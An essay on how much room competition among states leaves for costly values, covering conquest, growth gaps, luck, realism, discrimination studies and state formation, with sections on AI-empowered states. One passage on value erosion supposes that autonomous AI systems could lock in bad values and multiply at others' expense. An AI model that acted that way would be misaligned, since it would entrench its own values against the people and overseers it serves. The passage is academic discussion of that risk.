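# How Much Room Competition Leaves for Values Among States With Advanced AI

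## What does it mean for competition to leave a state slack?

States compete for wealth, technology and military strength. No world government enforces law among them or protects the losers, so each state relies in the end on its own force. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy. *AI Governance*, a handbook chapter written in 2022 by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, counts among its costs the roughly $2 trillion a year that the world then spent on its armed forces. A government takes some risk when it puts anything else ahead of strength, but governments do so all the time. They pay pensions and forbid torture, and some of them persecute minorities whose work would have made the country richer. How much of this can they do without losing to other states?

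Slack is the amount of competitive strength a state can give up for its values before rivals conquer it, outgrow it until it is irrelevant, or force it to change. A baker who closes on Sundays to be with family loses a day's takings. If the nearest other bakery is ten miles away, the shop survives, so the baker has slack. But if a rival opens across the road, trades seven days a week and uses the extra money to undercut the baker's prices, closing on Sundays may put the baker out of business. Similarly, suppose a government could finish its railways and mines years sooner with forced labour, but refuses. Its economy ends up somewhat smaller as a result. If no neighbour can use that difference to invade the state or control its trade, the government can keep refusing.

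A costly ideology is a set of political values, admirable or cruel, that lowers the competitive strength of the state that holds it. Slack can let a state keep either kind, so it is not good in itself. A regime that bars women from universities loses half of its potential engineers, but with enough slack it can keep the ban for generations.

The term "slack" comes from online essays about ordinary life. The discussion forum LessWrong defines it as the absence of binding constraints on behaviour, and lists a margin for error and the freedom to do the right thing among its benefits. *Another look at slack*, a philosopher's essay, raises the puzzle of how a constraint could fail to bind. For states the answer is fairly simple, since every state needs some minimum strength to survive, but only a state close to that minimum has to shape its policies around it.

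Scott Alexander's *Studies On Slack* (2020) uses an example from biology to argue that somewhat weaker selection can produce fitter animals. Animals with eyes outcompete those without, but an eye takes many mutations, and the early ones use energy without giving sight. Under total competition, animals with these early mutations die out before the eye is finished. With no competition at all, eyes would not spread either. Something similar may hold for states. A country that funds basic science or tolerates dissent can look wasteful in any given year and be stronger for it thirty years later, so whether an ideology counts as a disadvantage depends partly on the period considered.

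### Two questions in one

People who say competition "favours freedom" tend to combine two questions. One is whether oppressive states lose ground because freedom works better, for instance because free people invent more or officials who face critics make fewer blunders. If so, competition weakens tyranny, and slack helps it survive. The other is whether states with humane commitments lose ground because those commitments make them weaker. A government that will not spy on its citizens or bomb a city gives up an option, and if rivals can exploit that, it needs slack to keep the commitment. Both effects can occur at once, for different policies in the same country.

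Either way, the answer depends on the size of the competitive disadvantage and the strength of selection, the process by which some kinds of state become more common or more powerful because their rivals perish, fall behind or copy them. A ruinous policy can last for centuries if selection is weak, but even a small disadvantage may be fatal if selection is strong, especially if it slows growth and so compounds.

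Selection is strong when a little more effort spent on winning changes who wins, as it can between two evenly matched powers on a disputed border. It is weak for a state so far ahead that nothing it does will lose it the lead, or so far behind that nothing it does would help. *Technological Change and the International System*, a study covering two hundred years, found that this pressure varies. Countries adopted new technologies faster when power was less concentrated in the international system, as they sought to avoid attack or coercion. The study is about technology, not values, but a government rushing to adopt a technology has less room to refuse the social changes that come with it.

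It is easy to overstate how much acting on a value weakens a competitor, because some values also improve performance. Car makers advertise safety because buyers will pay for it, so competition in that market encourages safety. Competition threatens only the part of a value that does not improve performance. A state that educates its people because educated workers produce more will keep its schools however strong the competition, but it may stop teaching poetry.

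### Conquest, outgrowing and imitation

A rival can defeat a state's values in three ways. The most obvious is conquest, in which the victor replaces the institutions that protected those values. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, argues that sovereign territorial states succeeded partly because they were strong in this kind of contest. They standardised weights and measures within their borders, and this economic order went with a greater capacity to wage war than other forms of political organisation had.

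One state's economy can outgrow its neighbour's without violence. The slower-growing state may keep its constitution intact while it loses its say over trade rules, then over technical standards, and perhaps eventually over its own defence. Its values survive at home but shape a shrinking share of the world.

States also face pressure to imitate. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry brought American steam warships into Tokyo Bay and forced open Japan, whose rulers had limited its technology for centuries. The Meiji Restoration followed within fifteen years, and Japan began remaking itself to catch up, though nobody had annexed it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Dafoe describes a general pattern in which one group gains an advantage and the others must eventually adopt its ways or lose their resources to it.

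Imitation can also begin before any warship arrives, because lawmakers act on what they expect. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) traces how fear of falling behind China became a powerful argument in American politics against regulating AI. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China in the AI race, the Democrat Maria Cantwell also wanted to win, and Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Dafoe gives an older example from Mark Zuckerberg's prepared notes for an appearance before Congress, which included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Altman and Zuckerberg both ran firms that stood to gain from lighter rules, so their statements are poor evidence of how much the rules would have set the country back. They do show that the pressure works through belief, so a legislature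 that overestimates how much a value holds the country back can give it up just as completely as one that estimates this correctly.

A state may have plenty of slack against one of these dangers and very little against another. A mountainous country with a good army can be almost impossible to conquer and still fall decades behind other states.

### Sorting states by regime

Testing these ideas against history first requires deciding which states count as free. *Regimes of the World (RoW)* (Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg, 2018) reviews the yes-or-no codings that some researchers use. Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland require more than one legal party, an elected legislature and executive, and a past transfer of power under the electoral rules that brought the incumbent to office. Geddes, Wright and Frantz require reasonably fair, competitive elections in which more than a tenth of the population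 may vote, while Boix, Miller and Rosato set the suffrage threshold at a majority of men.

These details can change the results. Lührmann and colleagues cite work by Knutsen and Wig showing that the rule about power changing hands leads researchers to underestimate the effect of democracy on economic growth. This is probably because voters tend to keep governments that deliver growth. If a prosperous democracy re-elects the same party for decades, researchers who apply the rule count it as an autocracy and include its growth in the figures for autocracies.

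Other researchers grade countries by degree. The best-known graded measures today come from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project based at the University of Gothenburg that combines the judgments of more than 4,200 scholars and country experts into indices running from 0 to 1. Its Electoral Democracy Index covers the quality of elections, the right to vote, and freedom of expression and association. Its Liberal Democracy Index adds checks on the executive by courts and legislature, civil liberties and the rule of law. A graded index keeps more information, but a researcher who wants to count democracies has to choose an arbitrary cutoff. The political scientist Matthijs Bogaards found at least 14 ways of setting the cutoff for Freedom House scores and at least 18 for Polity scores, two older measures.

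Lührmann and colleagues divide the V-Dem scale into four types of regime. An electoral democracy must hold genuinely multiparty, free and fair elections and score above 0.5 on the electoral index. A liberal democracy must also pass tests of legal restraint and individual rights. Electoral autocracies hold multiparty elections that fall short of those standards, and closed autocracies have no real electoral contest for the top office. Using this scheme, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) count 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025 in *Democracy Report 2026*. Allowing for measurement error, they put the number of democracies between 74 and 95.

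The same report weights each country's liberal score by the size of its economy, and the resulting world average has fallen by more than 36 percent since its peak in 2000. The average drops when an autocracy such as China outgrows the rest, but it also drops when a large democracy becomes less liberal, and Nord and colleagues attribute the steep fall between 2024 and 2025 to the United States. Only the first kind of drop is outgrowing, while the second could be imitation under pressure or have purely domestic causes. The decline is therefore not simply a result of liberal states losing to rivals.

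The American case also shows why "liberal" and "democratic" need separate meanings. "Democratic" describes how people choose their rulers, while "liberal" describes the limits on what those rulers may do to them. In 2025 the United States lost its standing as a liberal democracy in the V-Dem data for the first time in more than fifty years, because checks on the president weakened sharply. Its electoral scores held steady, so it remains an electoral democracy. "Capitalist" describes private ownership and markets, which none of V-Dem's five core indices is designed to measure. V-Dem classifies Singapore, a market economy, as an electoral autocracy, and China, which has a large private sector, as a closed autocracy like North Korea. Singapore's wealth is therefore evidence about markets and competent administration, but much weaker evidence about whether a country does better without free elections.

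A liberal state is one with contested elections, civil liberties and legal limits on its rulers. An autocracy is one whose people cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections. Many states lie between the two.

### Value erosion, and the opposite hope

The best-known statement of the pessimistic view is Dafoe (2020), *AI Governance*. Dafoe starts from the familiar worry that developers who fear losing a race to build AI will cut corners on safety. He then generalises that intense competition gives decision-makers a reason to sacrifice any human value that trades off against competitive performance. His present-day examples include privacy and relative equality. In the long run, countries, companies or autonomous AI systems that lock in bad values, making them very hard to displace, could multiply at the expense of the rest. He calls this value erosion. It doesn't require bad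 intentions, since each party may regret the loss and still have good reason to go along with it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) reports MacInnes and colleagues' view that when states compete, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". On this view, even a technology that looks beneficial can leave people worse off if it makes unequal forms of state more competitive.

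The opposite hope, which has considerable historical support, is that competition rewards good institutions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) credits non-coercive competition with much of human progress, since firms drive down one another's prices, and science and culture favour ideas that are true or useful. Applied to states, the idea is that governments that treat people well end up with the inventors, taxpayers and willing soldiers.

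Dafoe takes up this objection in the 2022 chapter. He notes that life did not obviously improve after earlier technological revolutions, such as the adoption of agriculture. Living standards and liberty did rise after the industrial revolution, but he suggests that this happened because machines made human labour more productive and because educated, free workers became especially valuable in knowledge economies, so national power came to depend on them. He accepts the good record of the past two centuries and disputes only its cause. If he is right, the hope was justified for as long as states needed their people.

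### The AI-empowered state

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. An AI-empowered state is one whose economy, administration and armed forces run mainly on advanced AI instead of human labour. No such state exists yet. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that rivals might race to become one because automated labour could become the main source of a country's economic competitiveness and AI could let that country dominate others militarily.

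Both questions become more pressing in such a world. At present, a regime that jails its engineers or drives out its merchants loses output and taxes. Once machines do the engineering, much of that loss disappears, which may remove an important check on cruelty. A humane commitment to support a population that produces little would use resources without making the state stronger, though perhaps only a small share of an automated economy's output.

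Decency can put a group at a disadvantage even when it doesn't reduce the group's output. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a group which values many human lives, including its own, cannot credibly threaten to destroy them, so better technology for blackmail would mostly help reckless groups. This is a problem for the strategy-stealing assumption, the claim that an agent with good values can copy any strategy its rivals use. The paper also expects competition to encourage societies to hand over functions to AI in ways that erode important values. But it sees AI diplomats as a possible remedy, since they might broker bargains between rivals that human negotiators lack the time and information to reach.

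## When does competition weed out a costly ideology, and how fast?

Competition can remove a costly ideology only if states differ in what they value, the differences last, and they affect which states their rivals conquer, outgrow or copy. If every country gave its workers the same long holidays, all of them would produce less, but none would fall behind the others. *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection* (Rendall, 2022) quotes the economist Armen Alchian making this point about firms: the award goes to the fastest, "even if all the competitors loaf".

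Differences between states often don't last. In biology, genes pass traits from one generation to the next, and Rendall suggests that institutions, beliefs about foreign affairs and enduring material resources do the same for states. But a coup or an election can replace a country's ideology within a year, and the new government inherits the old economy. If a dictatorship stifles growth for thirty years and then falls, the democracy that follows has to compete as a poor country.

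A state's values don't always decide its fate. Germany overran Belgium and Norway in 1940 but did not invade Switzerland or Sweden. John Setear, whom Rendall quotes, doubts that the Swiss and the Swedes were so much more skillful at foreign policy than the Belgians and the Norwegians, and puts more weight on geography.

### Level costs and growth costs

Suppose two states start with equal economies, and one of them holds an ideology that costs it 10% of its output without slowing its growth. That state has 90% of its rival's strength after one year and still has 90% after five hundred, whether it spends the money on pensions or on palaces for its ruler. This is a level cost, and it amounts to a fixed delay. If both economies grow at 2% a year, the state with the costly ideology is always about five years behind.

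A growth cost, by contrast, compounds over time. If two economies start at the same size and one grows faster by d a year, the ratio between them after t years is e^(dt), where e is about 2.718. The ratio reaches two when dt equals 0.693. By one estimate, the growth rates of democracies and autocracies differ by 0.4 percentage points. With that gap, d is 0.004 and the ratio takes about 173 years to reach two. The table shows how large the state with the costly ideology would be, as a share of its rival.

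| Years | 10% level cost | Growth slower by 0.4 points | Growth slower by 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 90% | 90% | 61% |
| 50 | 90% | 82% | 37% |
| 100 | 90% | 67% | 14% |
| 200 | 90% | 45% | 2% |

For the first 26 years the 0.4-point growth cost does less damage than the 10% level cost, so a government that plans only a decade or two ahead may choose the growth cost even though it is worse in the long run. How much either cost matters depends on how big an advantage a rival needs. If a rival needed an economy three times as large to conquer the state, a growth gap of 2 points a year would give it that advantage in 55 years and a gap of 0.4 points in about 275, while a 10% level cost would never be enough.

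The same policy can impose either kind of cost, depending on what the state gives up to pay for it. A state that funds pensions by consuming less of other things bears a level cost. If it builds fewer factories and laboratories instead, its growth may slow, and the loss would then compound.

In real data, a one-time loss of output is hard to tell apart from a lasting reduction in growth. *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited* (Pesaran and Smith, 2026), a study of why countries' incomes differ, includes both in its model of output per head. In that model, a lasting feature of a country can raise or lower the path its economy follows, which affects growth only temporarily. It can also change how much the country gains from worldwide technical progress, for instance by making it more or less open to new ideas, and then the effect on growth continues. Over a short period, a harmful feature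 of either kind looks like slower growth. If a law eventually lowers output by 10%, with the loss spread over twenty years, annual growth will be about half a percentage point lower in those years. Projecting that gap forward for two centuries would suggest that the country falls to 35% of its rival's size, when it would actually stay at 90%.

Laggards might also catch up by copying the leaders' technology, which would stop a growth gap from compounding. There is little sign of a strong general tendency to catch up. Pesaran and Smith find that incomes in different countries converge very slowly, if at all, although each country returns fairly quickly to its own income path after a shock.

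### How long luck can hide a disadvantage

These figures assume that nothing else affects the two economies, but in practice one may have a debt crisis while the other finds oil. In Pesaran and Smith's data on 157 countries from 1950 to 2019, yearly growth per head had a standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points in the average country. Growth in a typical year therefore differed from the country's long-run average by roughly that much, which is fourteen times the 0.4-point gap.

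If two countries' good and bad years are unrelated, the standard deviation of the gap between their growth rates, s, is the square root of two times the 5.6 points for a single country, or about 7.9 points. Over t years, the ideology's effect adds up to d × t. Luck adds up more slowly, to about s × √t, because good and bad years partly cancel. The two are equal after (s/d)² years, which is roughly 390 years with s at 7.9 and d at 0.4.

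After a century, the difference in ideology alone would put the faster-growing state about 50% ahead. But luck would typically multiply or divide the ratio between the two states by about 2.2 over the same period. Even after 390 years, the state with the costly ideology would still be ahead about one time in six.

How long competition takes to weed out a costly ideology depends heavily on how steady the economies' growth is. In the steadiest country in the data, growth had a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points, and it would take 40 years if both countries were that steady. If both had the median country's standard deviation of 4.7 points, it would take about 280 years.

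The formula assumes that the 0.4-point gap stays constant for centuries, although few governments last that long. It also assumes that the two countries' luck is unrelated. Neighbours and trading partners often share booms and slumps, which don't affect the gap between them, and a correlation of one half would cut the wait in half. Most importantly, the formula treats all luck, good or bad, as permanent. Pesaran and Smith estimate that output per head returns to a country's own path with an average lag of about six years. If all luck faded at that rate, chance differences between two average countries would level off at around 17%, and a 0.4-point trend would overtake them in about 40 years. Some bad luck, such as losing a province or a generation of young men, clearly doesn't fade, so the wait for an average pair is probably between 40 and 390 years.

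Countries also differ in their average growth rates over the whole period, and waiting longer does not solve this problem. The standard deviation is 1.5 points, nearly four times the 0.4-point gap, and geography, neighbours, schooling and many other things contribute to it. If one picked two countries at random and gave one of them a 0.4-point handicap, that country would still have the higher average growth rate about two times in five.

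Luck matters less in large groups. With twenty independent pairs of countries instead of one, the 390 years shrink to about twenty. One kind of regime can therefore show an advantage on average long before any particular country benefits from it. But much of world politics depends on a handful of the largest states, which are too few for luck to average out much. Luck can also mislead governments that copy whoever has done well lately. When the growth gap is small, the recent winner may only have been lucky, and its imitators can adopt a costly ideology by mistake.

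### Counting doublings instead of years

If economies started to grow much faster, a costly ideology would do a state more damage each year, but not necessarily more over a given amount of growth. Suppose a state always grows 10% more slowly than its rival, so it grows 1.8% when the rival grows 2%, or 27% when the rival grows 30%. If the two start at the same size, then by the time the rival has doubled n times, the slower state has doubled 0.9n times and is 2^(-0.1n) of the rival's size.

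After ten doublings, which make the rival about a thousand times larger, the slower state is half the rival's size. This takes around 350 years at 2% growth and about 23 years at 30%.

Ten doublings is far from the physical limit. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts and the Sun emits about 3.8 × 10^26, which is roughly 44 doublings more. Over that range, a state that grows 10% more slowly than its rival falls to about 1/21 of the rival's size, while one that grows 1% more slowly falls to about 74%. A state can therefore survive a small sacrifice of growth even over an enormous expansion, but a moderate sacrifice leaves it a minor power unless it can postpone spending on its values until the expansion is over.

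How late a state reaches a given size matters, as well as its size relative to a rival. The state that grows 10% more slowly would complete 44 doublings after its rival did, with a delay of about five of the rival's doubling times. If the rival's economy doubled every year, the delay would be about five years. That might be harmless or fatal, depending on whether the rival had used those years to take the available energy and materials for itself.

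All this assumes that an ideology slows growth by a fixed proportion. If it instead lowers growth by a fixed 0.4 points a year, it does less harm when growth is rapid. At 2% growth, losing 0.4 points slows growth by 20%, and a state that starts level with its rival is a quarter of the rival's size after the rival has doubled ten times. At 30% growth, the same loss slows growth by little more than 1%, and the state is still 91% of its rival's size after ten doublings. Which assumption fits depends on the policy. A rule that adds a tenth to the time needed to build anything would slow growth by the same proportion at any speed, but an occasional crisis that destroys a fixed share of output would not.

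### How hard do states compete?

We can calculate how fast a state falls behind, but whether it loses its values as a result depends on what rivals do with their lead. The pessimistic answer comes from realism, the school of international relations that explains states' behavior mainly by their pursuit of power and security.

Kenneth Waltz gave this answer its evolutionary form in his *Theory of International Politics* (1979), which did not assume that governments are rational. The political scientist John Mearsheimer explains in *Reckless States and Realism* (2009) that Waltz relied instead on a process of selection, in which states that follow successful practices tend to rise and the rest "fall by the wayside". The idea came from economics, where Alchian and others had argued in the early 1950s that markets could fill up with profitable firms even if no manager knew how to maximise profit,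 because the unprofitable ones would close. Stephen Enke compared the surviving firms to houseflies inside a warm house on a cold night, which need not be cleverer than the flies dying outside.

Waltz described two ways a costly ideology could be weeded out among states. Competition removes weak states, and a process he called socialisation leads others to imitate strong ones. According to Rendall, Waltz expected the states that flourished to be those that put expedience before ideology, depended little on others, and avoided deals that would benefit their partners more than themselves. If he was right, states have very little room to restrain themselves out of principle.

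Mearsheimer (2026), in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, finds great-power competition in every period from 1800 to the present. According to a summary in the magazine *India's World*, published under the same title, he writes that states in anarchy "have no choice but to compete". He counts nine wars between great powers from 1800 to 1945. He expects the United States, China and Russia to remain the three great powers for the next fifty years.

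This is good evidence that rivalry persists, but weaker evidence that it determines what states value at home. One of Mearsheimer's own examples suggests that competition leaves considerable slack. He argues that between 1992 and 2016, when the United States was the only great power, it tried to spread liberal democracy and helped China grow rich in the hope that China would become liberal too. Instead, China stayed illiberal and turned its wealth into military strength. On his account, the United States lost its position as the sole great power by pursuing a hopeful liberal policy, yet he still ranks it first of the three great powers. (American companies also made money in China, so liberal values were probably not the whole reason for the policy.) His forecast also depends heavily on population. He doubts that China will overtake the United States by 2076, because China's population is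 ageing and shrinking while the United States can add people through immigration. Such population differences could easily outweigh a 0.4-point gap in growth per head.

Rendall starts replying to the realists by noting that few states disappear, especially since the Second World War. Norway, Niger and North Korea all survive despite having very little in common. Sweden, Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands stopped competing as great powers long ago and outlasted stronger states that kept competing. States tend to disappear in waves around major wars, with long quiet periods in between.

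Rendall argues that it is hard to become a great power and remain one. He compares Sweden with Prussia after the seventeenth century. Sweden gave up its ambitions and had three fairly tranquil centuries. Prussia kept expanding and became the core of a Germany that twice tried to dominate Europe and ended up partitioned. Sweden kept its people safer, but Prussia did far more to shape the world. During a crisis over Morocco in 1911, Helmuth von Moltke the younger, chief of the German general staff, complained that without a firmer stand Germans would be left to make money and "develop into ninnies". States whose leaders think like that take risks that cautious states avoid, and sometimes they succeed. Rendall concludes that the most powerful states will tend to behave as if they wanted to maximise their influence, even if that makes them somewhat less secure.

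A state's slack depends on what it is trying to keep. A country that wants only to stay independent and govern itself may be able to give up a great deal of strength. If it also wants its values to shape the rules that others live under, it needs to remain among the strongest states, and there competition may favour ambition and aggression over restraint. That advantage need not last, and a cruel ideology that helps a state for ten years can prove disastrous over fifteen. Rendall's example is the extreme nationalism of Germany and Japan in the 1930s, which let them mobilise more than would be expected from their resources but eventually united stronger countries against them.

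Mearsheimer would answer that survival has to come first, because a state that does not survive cannot pursue anything else. Rendall thinks this is like saying that a firm's main aim must be to avoid bankruptcy, which a very cautious firm can do without ever growing. They disagree partly about how much danger states are in. Rendall finds it hard to see how NATO expansion threatened Russia's survival when Russia has a large nuclear arsenal, and he thinks the war in Ukraine makes more sense as a defence of Russian influence.

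Competition for power inside a state can also counteract the pressure from competition between states. Nationalism made armies stronger, as Napoleon's France had shown, but many European kings were wary of it because it threatened their own right to rule. For decades, politicians who appealed to nationalism did badly at home, even though it would have made their countries more powerful. In democracies, domestic competition now often favors caution, because voters die in wars and fund them through taxes, so they tend to reward leaders who keep them safe.

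Democracies have kept their influence despite this caution, and Rendall explains why by comparing them with firms managed by their own workers. These firms put more weight on protecting jobs and do not simply maximise profit, yet many survive for decades against ordinary competitors, probably because workers who share in the earnings work harder and need less supervision. He argues that something similar happened in the Cold War, when the Soviet Union competed harder but from a smaller economic base. A value that puts a state at a disadvantage in one respect can survive if the same institutions make up for it in another. This is only an analogy, though, and we cannot infer from it how long the offsetting advantage will last.

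### What happened to prejudiced employers

Economists have measured something close to this process in the labour market. In 1957 Gary Becker theorised that some employers dislike hiring a certain group and will pay to avoid it. Suppose men and women do equally good work, but men earn 100 a day and women 90. An employer who acts as if each woman cost an extra 5 still hires women, because 95 is less than 100. An employer who acts as if each woman cost an extra 15 hires men, and pays 100 for work that a rival gets for 90.

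In Becker's theory, Kenneth Arrow noted, "only the least discriminatory firms survive" in the long run. Competition would then weed out a cruel preference even if nobody's attitudes changed. Yet discrimination has persisted, which Arrow considered a serious problem for the theory. Either competition is weaker than the theory assumes, or something other than distaste explains much of the discrimination.

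Weber and Zulehner (2009), in *Competition and Gender Prejudice*, tested the prediction on 29,935 new firms in Austria. They could not observe prejudice directly, so they used the share of women among a firm's staff in its first year, compared with the industry average. Firms in the lowest quarter closed about 18 months earlier than firms with a typical share of women, a large difference given that the median firm's recorded life was 6.25 years. Survival did not differ between firms in the middle and at the top of the range. Competition therefore seems to have put little or no pressure on firms with milder prejudice.

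A low share of women may reflect chance or the type of work. If it were only chance, the pattern should be weaker among larger firms, where one or two hires change the share less, but it was stronger there. Weber and Zulehner also used variation in how many women employers were hiring in each region and industry to test whether the number of women itself affected survival. The estimates pointed the same way, but many were too imprecise to be conclusive.

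Firms also adjusted, perhaps by imitating others. Those that began with few women and survived later hired more of them, much as a state might keep its independence by giving up a costly policy.

*Are Firms That Discriminate More Likely to Go Out of Business?* (Pager 2016) measures discrimination more directly. In 2004 Pager and her colleagues sent teams of young men, one black, one white and one Latino, to apply in person for jobs in New York with matching fictitious résumés. White applicants got a callback or an offer 31% of the time and black applicants 15%. She later checked whether 139 of these employers were still in business in 2010, after the financial crisis. Of those that had discriminated against the black applicant, 36% had closed, compared with 17% of the rest.

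Only 33 employers in the sample had discriminated, so the 36% amounts to about a dozen closures, and a single round of applications can easily mislabel an employer. Pager also notes that managers who hire on a gut feeling may also make bad financial decisions, in which case discrimination would be more a sign of poor management than a cause of failure. Even if her result is accurate, nearly two-thirds of the discriminating employers were still in business after one of the worst recessions in decades.

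Weber and Zulehner report that earlier studies consistently found less evidence of discrimination where competition was stronger. One of them, by Hellerstein, Neumark and Troske, found that American manufacturing plants with more women made higher profits, particularly among plants with market power, where weak competition let them set their own prices. Pager explains that a biased employer with market power can afford to give up some profit. However, the more profitable plants did not grow faster or change hands more often over the next five years, so the study detected a cost of discrimination but no selection against it in that period.

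Even strong competition might not drive out biased employers, because job-seekers have limited information and cannot compare every employer, and because replacing staff is expensive. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) describes models in which the presence of some biased employers leads all employers, including unbiased ones, to make different offers to equally productive people. The biased firms can then survive. A humane state may face something similar if it adjusts its policies to a world in which many other states are cruel.

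The Austrian study adds the simpler reason that new firms keep arriving. In Weber and Zulehner's model, the founders of these firms share the wider society's prejudices and do not know what those prejudices will cost them. The market removes the most prejudiced firms, but other prejudiced firms replace them, so the pay gap between men and women never closes. Austria's actual gap was roughly stable for decades. In 2003–2005, women working full-time earned about 22% less than men, and about 12% less after allowing for differences in qualifications and type of job.

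States face much less of this pressure than Austrian start-ups. They rarely cease to exist, and a state that performs poorly can go on taxing its citizens long after a firm with the same record would have run out of credit. A costly ideology can also return without a new state forming, since a revolution or an election can bring it to power in a country that had prospered without it.

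## How has competition between states changed what they value?

European states once faced far more danger than most states do now. The historical sociologist Charles Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. He thought war explained much of this change, and also why the surviving states came to resemble one another.

### War and taxation

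Tilly's *Coercion, Capital, and European States* begins with rulers who want to defeat their neighbours. Armies cost money, so these rulers need taxes, and collecting taxes requires clerks, records, courts, and soldiers to deal with people who refuse to pay. The tax offices remain after the war and help pay for a larger army in the next one. Neighbouring rulers then have to build something similar or risk losing. Few rulers set out to create a modern state, but they gradually built one as they prepared for war.

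The effect on ordinary people varied widely. Russia had little trade to tax, so its rulers took men and grain by force and helped landlords keep peasants in serfdom. In the Dutch Republic, merchants held much of the wealth and could move it elsewhere, so the government had to bargain with them. Tilly argues that bargaining over taxes and military service helped create parliaments and civil rights, because people who paid for wars could demand something in return. War forced every state to raise money and soldiers, but for centuries a state could do that with either serfs or a parliament. Competition therefore seems to have left states more choice in how they treated people than in what they had to be able to do.

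*War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* questions part of this account. Leaders also have rivals at home, so they want as much revenue as possible even when no foreign army threatens them. The paper also suggests that competition produces large, centralised states only where states interact densely. In sparser systems it produces large but decentralised empires, which may leave local laws and religions mostly alone. If so, even strong competition need not push every region towards the same institutions.

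### Why territorial states replaced the Hansa

Spruyt starts around 1300, when he thinks a European empire or a state ruled by the Church no longer had much chance. Three kinds of political organisation were then competing for the wealth of long-distance trade: territorial kingdoms such as France, city-states such as Venice, and leagues of towns. The best-known league was the Hansa, a group of mainly German trading towns with no fixed borders and no sovereign.

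The Hansa sometimes won wars, but it had trouble controlling its members. A town that broke an agreement kept the profits, while every town in the league shared the losses. In the sixteenth century, English negotiators asked for a list of members so they would know which ships could claim the league's privileges. The Hansa refused, fearing that England would lure towns away one at a time. When England complained about piracy, the league answered that it had no control over individual towns. Foreign rulers therefore had little reason to trust the league's promises.

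At the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, the princes refused to recognise the Hansa but let Bremen, Hamburg and Lübeck take part as independent cities. Spruyt argues that the cities were accepted because each could speak for a definite territory. Military and economic strength cannot explain it, he argues, since many small and weak cities remained legitimate members of the system for centuries afterwards. Conquest only partly explains the spread of territorial states. Towns also left the Hansa for the protection of territorial rulers, and German princes copied the laws and administration of territorial states.

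Mutual recognition can ease the competitive pressure on a weak state, because its neighbours may find it more useful as a partner than as a conquest. However, recognition at Westphalia had little to do with how governments treated their people, since both absolute monarchies and the Dutch Republic qualified.

Venice shows how long an oppressive arrangement could last. The towns it ruled kept much of their autonomy, but their inhabitants lacked the benefits of Venetian citizenship and called Venice "the city of three thousand tyrants". When a foreign power threatened, the inhabitants often preferred it to Venice, so Venice had to keep soldiers in the towns. There is also evidence that Venice held back some mainland industries to protect its own. These policies probably made the state poorer and harder to defend. Still, the Italian city-states lasted until Napoleon absorbed them, long after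 their decline had begun.

The territorial state then spread to the rest of the world, but this is weaker evidence that it worked better, because colonies that inherited borders and ministries from European empires had not chosen them over the alternatives. Spruyt, in *War, Trade, and State Formation*, notes that Europeans transplanted the territorial state, and that states elsewhere formed much faster and under heavy outside pressure.

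### Why fewer states die

In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal studies when states have lost their independence since 1816. About half the countries on a map from that year no longer exist, and most of the deaths she counts were violent. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were especially likely to die because each rival feared that the other would take them first. A humane government and a cruel one in the same dangerous place could therefore both lose their independence, so we can learn little from a list of dead states about which values weakened them.

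Since 1945, it has become rare for one state to eliminate another by force. Fazal attributes much of this to a norm against conquest, which the United States in particular supported. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition led by the United States drove it out within seven months. Under such a norm, even a state too weak to defend itself can survive, which gives both generous welfare states and brutal dictatorships more room to pursue what they value.

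But a state can survive and still lose its values. Fazal finds that when powerful states could no longer annex a country, they sometimes replaced its government instead. The Soviet Union did this in Hungary in 1956, when it crushed a reforming government but left the borders unchanged. Counts of state death exclude such cases, so they overstate how safe a government's values have become.

In Tilly's account, a threatened state must tax more or risk conquest. A state with a powerful ally has more choice, and democracies and autocracies have used it differently. According to *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* (2016), after 1945 democracies with strong allies responded to military pressure by cutting taxes in the short term and shifting public spending towards social programmes. Their taxes rose only in the long run, as part of a new bargain with citizens. Autocracies with strong allies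 raised taxes quickly and took as much wealth as they could, but did not build lasting tax institutions.

### The pressure to modernise

Governments can feel competitive pressure even when nobody is likely to annex them. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Helen Milner and Sondre Solstad measure how quickly countries took up twenty important technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors. They use more than 90,000 observations from nearly 160 countries over almost two centuries, starting in 1820. Adoption came in worldwide waves and was faster when power was spread among more states. Changes in the concentration of power also came before changes in adoption, which is some evidence that the first caused the second.

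One explanation starts from the fact that most countries import most of their technology. In 1995 the seven largest industrialised economies accounted for about 84% of the world's spending on research and development. A government can usually get new technology from abroad, but established industries may lobby against it and workers may fear for their jobs. Giving in to these groups does a government little harm when foreign rivals seem weak, but when those rivals seem dangerous, falling behind them seems worse than facing opposition at home.

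In 1931, Stalin said the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up: "Either we do it, or we shall go under." The Soviet Union did industrialise, through a programme of forced collectivisation that killed millions of people. The German invasion ten years later showed that the danger was real, but that doesn't mean every cruelty in the programme made the country stronger. A foreign threat can give a ruler a reason to modernise and also an excuse for policies that have little to do with it.

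The link is less certain than the 90,000 observations make it look. Concentration of power is a property of the whole international system, so in any year it has the same value for every country. The study therefore has fewer than two hundred yearly values for concentration, all from a single world history in which wars, trade and the distribution of power often changed together.

### How a useful invention can make life worse

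Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue in *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024) that competitive pressure strongly influences how far states support human flourishing. New technology changes which kinds of state are most effective. If it favours states that treat their people well, competition spreads good treatment. But an invention that looks useful can lower people's well-being if it favours unequal states, a point that *Gradual Disempowerment* takes from their paper.

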